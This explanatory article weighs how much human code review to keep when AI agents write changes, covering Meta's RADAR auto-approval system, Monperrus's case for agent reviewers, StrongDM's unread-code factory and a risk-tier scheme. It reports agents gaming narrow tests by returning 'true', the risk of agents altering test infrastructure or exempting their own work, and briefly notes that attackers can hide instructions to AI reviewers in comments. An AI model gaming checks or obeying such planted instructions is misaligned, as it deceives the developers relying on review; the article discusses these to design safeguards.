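When reviewers have too much to read, a team can find more reviewers, ask the agents for fewer changes, or let some changes through unread. Many projects already let some through unread, whether or not anyone decided to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that about 14% of merged human-written pull requests in its GitHub sample had no human review. For agent-written pull requests, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 but had fallen to near that of human-written ones by early 2026.

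These figures depend on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts, and less otherwise.

The three main views are that a person should read every change, only the risky changes, or almost none.

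### A person reads every change

Debian and OWASP are the usual examples of the strictest policy. Newman and colleagues describe both as requiring human review of every pull request. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* points out that many developers give agents their own full permissions and little oversight. If nobody watched the agent work, the review before the merge may be the only time a person looks at the code.

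Debian's rule on AI-assisted work puts the duty to review on the contributor. Debian's members voted on competing proposals about language models from 15 to 28 August, according to its *General Resolution* (2026). Under the text quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they add it to Debian, and they are responsible for it. They are encouraged, but not required, to disclose their use of AI. The quoted passage doesn't mention a second reader. Other projects have similar rules. In a count that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub had a policy on AI, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

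The main advantage of reading everything is that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. Almost any sorting rule would have classified the full stop that disabled a sandbox in xz Utils as harmless. But the policy works only if people have time to follow it. The shop developer in the earlier example can read about 36 typical changes a week. If a hundred changes need review, the developer will have to approve most of them unread, and the records will wrongly show that a person checked them.

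### Meta's sorting by risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can merge without a human reader. Over a year, the number of significant lines per human-merged change at Meta rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

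RADAR puts each change through a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

1. **Source.** RADAR looks at who or what made the change. Some come from scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many files. If the script uses no language model, a person approves it once and its changes skip the risk score and the AI reviewer below.
2. **Scope.** Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on companies' financial reporting) and anything that needs an additional review.
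3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. The cut-off depends on the source. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, but the safest 50% do if they come from an automated source with a good record.
4. **AI reviewer.** A language model reads the code and must place every part of it in a safe category, such as documentation or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
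5. **Automated validation.** The change must also pass ordinary checks before it merges.

Agents that work from standing instructions, which Meta calls runbooks, face further conditions. Each runbook needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. It also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so that one bad runbook can't change too much of the codebase at once. RADAR blocks runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents can't alter the testing infrastructure without a person seeing it. Even an approved change waits for a set time, during which anyone reviewing it can still reject it.

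A change written by a person can merge at once if it passes the first check, and a colleague reads it afterwards. A stricter check then decides whether to waive that later reading too.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that the system eases the review bottleneck without making the live service less safe.

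The comparison can't establish that, because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% contain only 40% of the harmful changes, so their incident rate is less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if both groups get the same review. RADAR adds several more filters, so selection could explain much of the difference. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two halves. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random.

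The effect of loosening the rules is also unclear. Meta moved one cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The paper doesn't give the earlier approval rate or the incident rate among the newly admitted changes. It also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The other speed result, a 35% cut in the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, is plausible.

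RADAR shows that a large company can accept hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes without human review and without obvious disaster, but it doesn't show what human reviewers would have caught.

### Agents read nearly everything

Monperrus would let agents approve most features, bug fixes, dependency updates and restructuring. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people, and that mandatory human review creates a queue. He says that developers spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that as AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer faults for a person to find.

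Monperrus has thin evidence that agents review as well as people. He cites two papers, which he dates to 2022 and 2023. The earlier one presents CodeReviewer, a model trained on diffs and review comments. According to Monperrus, its comments were at least comparable to those of trained reviewers on "a significant fraction" of the test set. That doesn't show that it finds the same faults, and the model predates the agents he wants teams to rely on. He also cites agents' high scores on SWE-bench, but those measure whether an agent can fix a problem that someone has already described, while a reviewer has to find problems without being told about them.

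Newer results are more favourable to AI reviewers but still don't support replacing people everywhere. In the bug collection that Yang and colleagues built, Claude Opus 5 alone let through 57% more bugs than people and the model together. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Whether catching the extra bugs is worth a person's time depends on how much harm they do, which is a reason to sort changes by risk.

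Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change when it is unsure, whereas a person will usually admit doubt. He suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, and that developers of AI reviewers train them to admit uncertainty. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or a variable name, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. That risk alone is a good reason to keep a human reader on a project that accepts changes from strangers.

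Monperrus is less persuasive about what people learn from review. An agent can explain any change on request, but people have to know there is something to ask about. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he was reluctant to hand review over because it was his "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Monperrus accepts that teams will lose informal conversation and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for it, but these would take up some of the hours he expects to save.

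Besides regulated code, he would also keep human approval for high-risk changes and new architecture. In his conclusion he adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, which could include a lot of ordinary work. For example, the shop's staff may know that elderly customers often mistype their passwords, but if nobody wrote that down, no agent can judge whether five attempts are enough.

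With these exceptions, Monperrus ends up closer to Meta than his title suggests. They differ more on which changes need a person and who decides. Meta's fixed rules send some code to a person however a model rates it. Monperrus also allows for an explicit risk threshold, but otherwise relies on the reviewing agent to refer changes to a person. An agent that misunderstands a change can also misjudge its risk, and then no person will see it. His list of routine work also includes too much. It covers dependency updates, which can bring in someone else's malicious code, as happened on systems that installed the backdoored versions of xz Utils.

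StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, goes further than Monperrus. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there that works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". A second rule forbids people to write code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues. He says they started with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that just returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing any work.

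The team replaced most of that testing with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, so the agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. A language model then estimates what share of all the scenario runs would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta.

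This is a serious substitute for reading code, and keeping scenarios away from the agent is a good idea for any team. A scenario in which a customer enters five wrong passwords and then the right one would expose the `> 5` in the login limit. But someone has to think of that scenario, and a person who never looks at the code has fewer clues about what to try. An imitation of Okta that gets a detail wrong will also pass code that fails with the real service. McCarthy publishes no figures on defects, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. It is also expensive, as he suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, or about $250,000 over a working year.

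Some changes are too large for anyone to read line by line. In 2026, Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, which would take one person about 33 full working weeks to read, even at 400 lines an hour. In a port, the old program shows what the new one should do, so a team can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference. A new feature such as the login limit has no older version to compare it with, so someone has to specify the correct results.

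### Which changes reviewers would accept

Reviewers already draw a line between changes that need an explanation and changes that don't. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, once the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
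|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor that claims to change no behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop, 32.6 percentage points, was for refactors, or restructuring. That caution is reasonable because a refactor is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, and passing tests confirm this only for the behaviour they check. *Articulate but Wrong* also found that models change behaviour when refactoring without detecting that they have done so.

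Yet Meta's AI reviewer classifies refactoring as safe, and Monperrus counts it as routine work. A team can resolve part of this disagreement by checking how the edit was made. A renaming tool applies the same fixed rules in every file, while a language model that rewrites a function may change how the function handles an empty list. Meta makes this distinction for its scripts, and a smaller team can do the same.

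The kind of change mattered more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Acceptance of human-written changes ranged from 8.4% to 86.2% depending on the kind of change, a much wider gap than the one between human and AI authors for any single kind. Few respondents would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, whoever wrote it. The measured gaps between human and AI authors may be too large, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat them as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. The answers concern only explanations, and someone who needs no explanation may still want to read the diff.

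### Building risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of changes that get the same scrutiny because a mistake in any of them would do similar harm. Three tiers are enough for most teams: a person reads the change before the merge, a person reads it within a few days after the merge, or nobody reads it unless it is picked in a random sample. A change's tier depends on four properties.

**What the code touches** matters most. At the shop, logins, payments, permissions and customer data belong in the top tier, along with build scripts, dependencies and the settings for automated checks. The team can list the relevant files and folders so that a program can assign the tier. Only a person should be able to change that list, because an agent could otherwise exempt its own work.

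**Reversibility** is whether the team can undo a change's consequences as well as its code. Reverting the code fixes a bad page layout, but it can't recall emails already sent to 10,000 customers.

**Test strength** depends on whether tests that the agent didn't write cover the changed lines, and on how well those tests do in mutation testing. Respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues also wanted evidence suited to the change. One would require a database change to include the table's size, the database's plan for running the query and a note on how to reverse the change.

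**Novelty** is a reason to read a change even if it looks safe. If agents have corrected 200 spelling mistakes without trouble, the team has some evidence that the next correction will be safe too. But somebody should read the result the first time an agent translates the help pages into Spanish. Meta applies the same idea with its 60-day record for each runbook, though a clean record is weak evidence if only a few changes have merged.

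The riskiest property should decide the tier. An average would let a one-line change to permissions through because it is easy to revert and well tested. At the shop, the result might look like this:

| Change | Deciding property | When a person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the help page | None is risky | Only if sampled |
| Rename a function with a renaming tool | None is risky, and the tool follows fixed rules | Only if sampled; a person checks the command |
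| Add a way to sort products by price | New, but easy to revert | Within two days of the merge |
| Restructure the password check | Touches logins | Before the merge |
| Delete an old column of customer addresses | Can't be undone without a backup | Before the merge |

A stack of related changes should get the same tier as its riskiest part. Otherwise an agent or a hurried developer can split a risky change into pieces that each look harmless. The rule that deletes failed logins after ten minutes would be one such piece.

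Many developers already do some of this informally. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% said they assess a change's risk to decide how much attention it needs. Written tiers let colleagues see those judgements and object to them before something goes wrong.

### An illustrative allocation of 20 hours

An invented example shows why sorting changes by risk can help. Suppose agents produce 100 changes in a week, and reviewers have 20 hours. Eighty changes are low-risk, each with a 2% chance of a fault that causes a loss of 1 unit, which could be €100 or an hour of repair work. The other twenty are high-risk, each with a 10% chance of a fault that causes a loss of 50 units.

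With no review, the expected loss is:

80 × 0.02 × 1 + 20 × 0.10 × 50 = 101.6

Almost all of it comes from the high-risk changes. Perfect review of the other 80 would save only 1.6 units.

If the reviewers divide their time evenly, each change gets 12 minutes. Suppose they find 20% of the faults at that pace. If they spend all 20 hours on the high-risk changes, each gets an hour, and suppose they then find 60%. The last two rows of the table show what happens if four of the 80 "low-risk" changes were really high-risk:

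| Policy | Loss from low-risk changes | Loss from high-risk changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the time evenly | 1.3 | 80 | 81 |
| Read only the high-risk changes | 1.6 | 40 | 42 |
| Spread evenly, four changes mislabelled | 1.2 | 96 | 97 |
| Read only those labelled high-risk, four mislabelled | 1.5 | 60 | 62 |

Concentrating the time halves the loss. The four mislabelled changes then add 20 units because nobody reads them, which cancels half the benefit. But they would also have raised the loss under even reading, to 97, so sorting still gives a much lower loss. With these numbers, about 40 of the 80 labels would have to be wrong before spreading the time evenly was better.

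That result depends on the assumption that an hour's reading finds three times as many faults as 12 minutes. If reviewers found only 30% of the faults in an hour, the loss would be 72 instead of 42, and ten wrong labels would cancel the advantage. A team can estimate its own rates by planting faults, as described in the previous section.

The team can also check for wrong labels by reading a random sample of low-risk changes. Suppose the reviewers spend two of their 20 hours each week reading ten of the 80 low-risk changes, which still leaves 54 minutes for each high-risk change. If four of the 80 are mislabelled, the sample has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. Over four such weeks, the chance rises to 89%. The reader only has to notice that a change could do more harm than its tier allows, and doesn't need to find a fault in it. When a label turns out to be wrong, the team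 should fix the rule that produced it and look for other changes that the same rule mislabelled.

### Protecting users from unread changes

Unread changes will contain some faults, so the team needs to limit how many customers each fault reaches. In a limited release, a small share of customers get the new version first while the team watches for errors. If something goes wrong, a program or a person sends those customers back to the old version.

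Suppose the shop has 2,000 logins an hour, and an unread change breaks the login page. If the team needs half an hour to notice and reverse it, 1,000 attempts fail. If only 5% of visitors have the new version, 50 fail.

Rare faults take longer to appear. With 5% of visitors, the new version handles 100 logins an hour. If it fails for one login in 1,000, the team will see about one such failure every ten hours, probably among dozens of failed logins by customers who forgot their passwords. A limited release that lasts 15 minutes would almost certainly miss the fault. The shop should limit the new version to a few visitors for at least a day and compare its error rate with that of the old version over the same hours.

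Some faults never show up in monitoring. The faulty login limit, for example, produces no error messages, and a change that writes passwords to a log causes no visible problem until someone reads the log. Limited release therefore protects well against broken pages and slow servers but poorly against security faults. This is another reason to keep logins in the top tier, however good the monitoring is.

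Fast reversal also needs preparation. Someone has to be on call, the old version has to work with any data the new one has written, and the team should have practised the procedure. Unread changes should go out in small batches so that the person on call can tell which one caused a problem.

Meta had most of these safeguards in place before RADAR. Its changes go through automated tests and staged releases, and engineers watch the logs afterwards and can roll a change back quickly. Meta can also pause automatic merging for any source that causes an incident. Adams and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to companies with less reliable tests or less gradual releases. A team that deploys every merge to all its customers at once should start with a very small bottom tier.

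### When a rule requires a named approver

The team can't always decide for itself, because a law, a customer's contract or the rules of an open-source project may require a particular person to approve each change. RADAR excludes code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act whatever its risk score, and Monperrus also makes an exception for this kind of code. The team should identify these rules before it builds its tiers. It should send every change they cover to a person with enough time to read it, because approving a change unread formally meets the requirement but has no practical value.

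Where no such rule applies, somebody should still be answerable for unread changes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. A practical answer is to make a person responsible for each exemption. Meta does roughly this when a person vets a mechanical script once instead of vetting every change it makes. The shop could keep a short list of the kinds of change that nobody reads, recording who approved each exemption and when it expires unless that person renews it.
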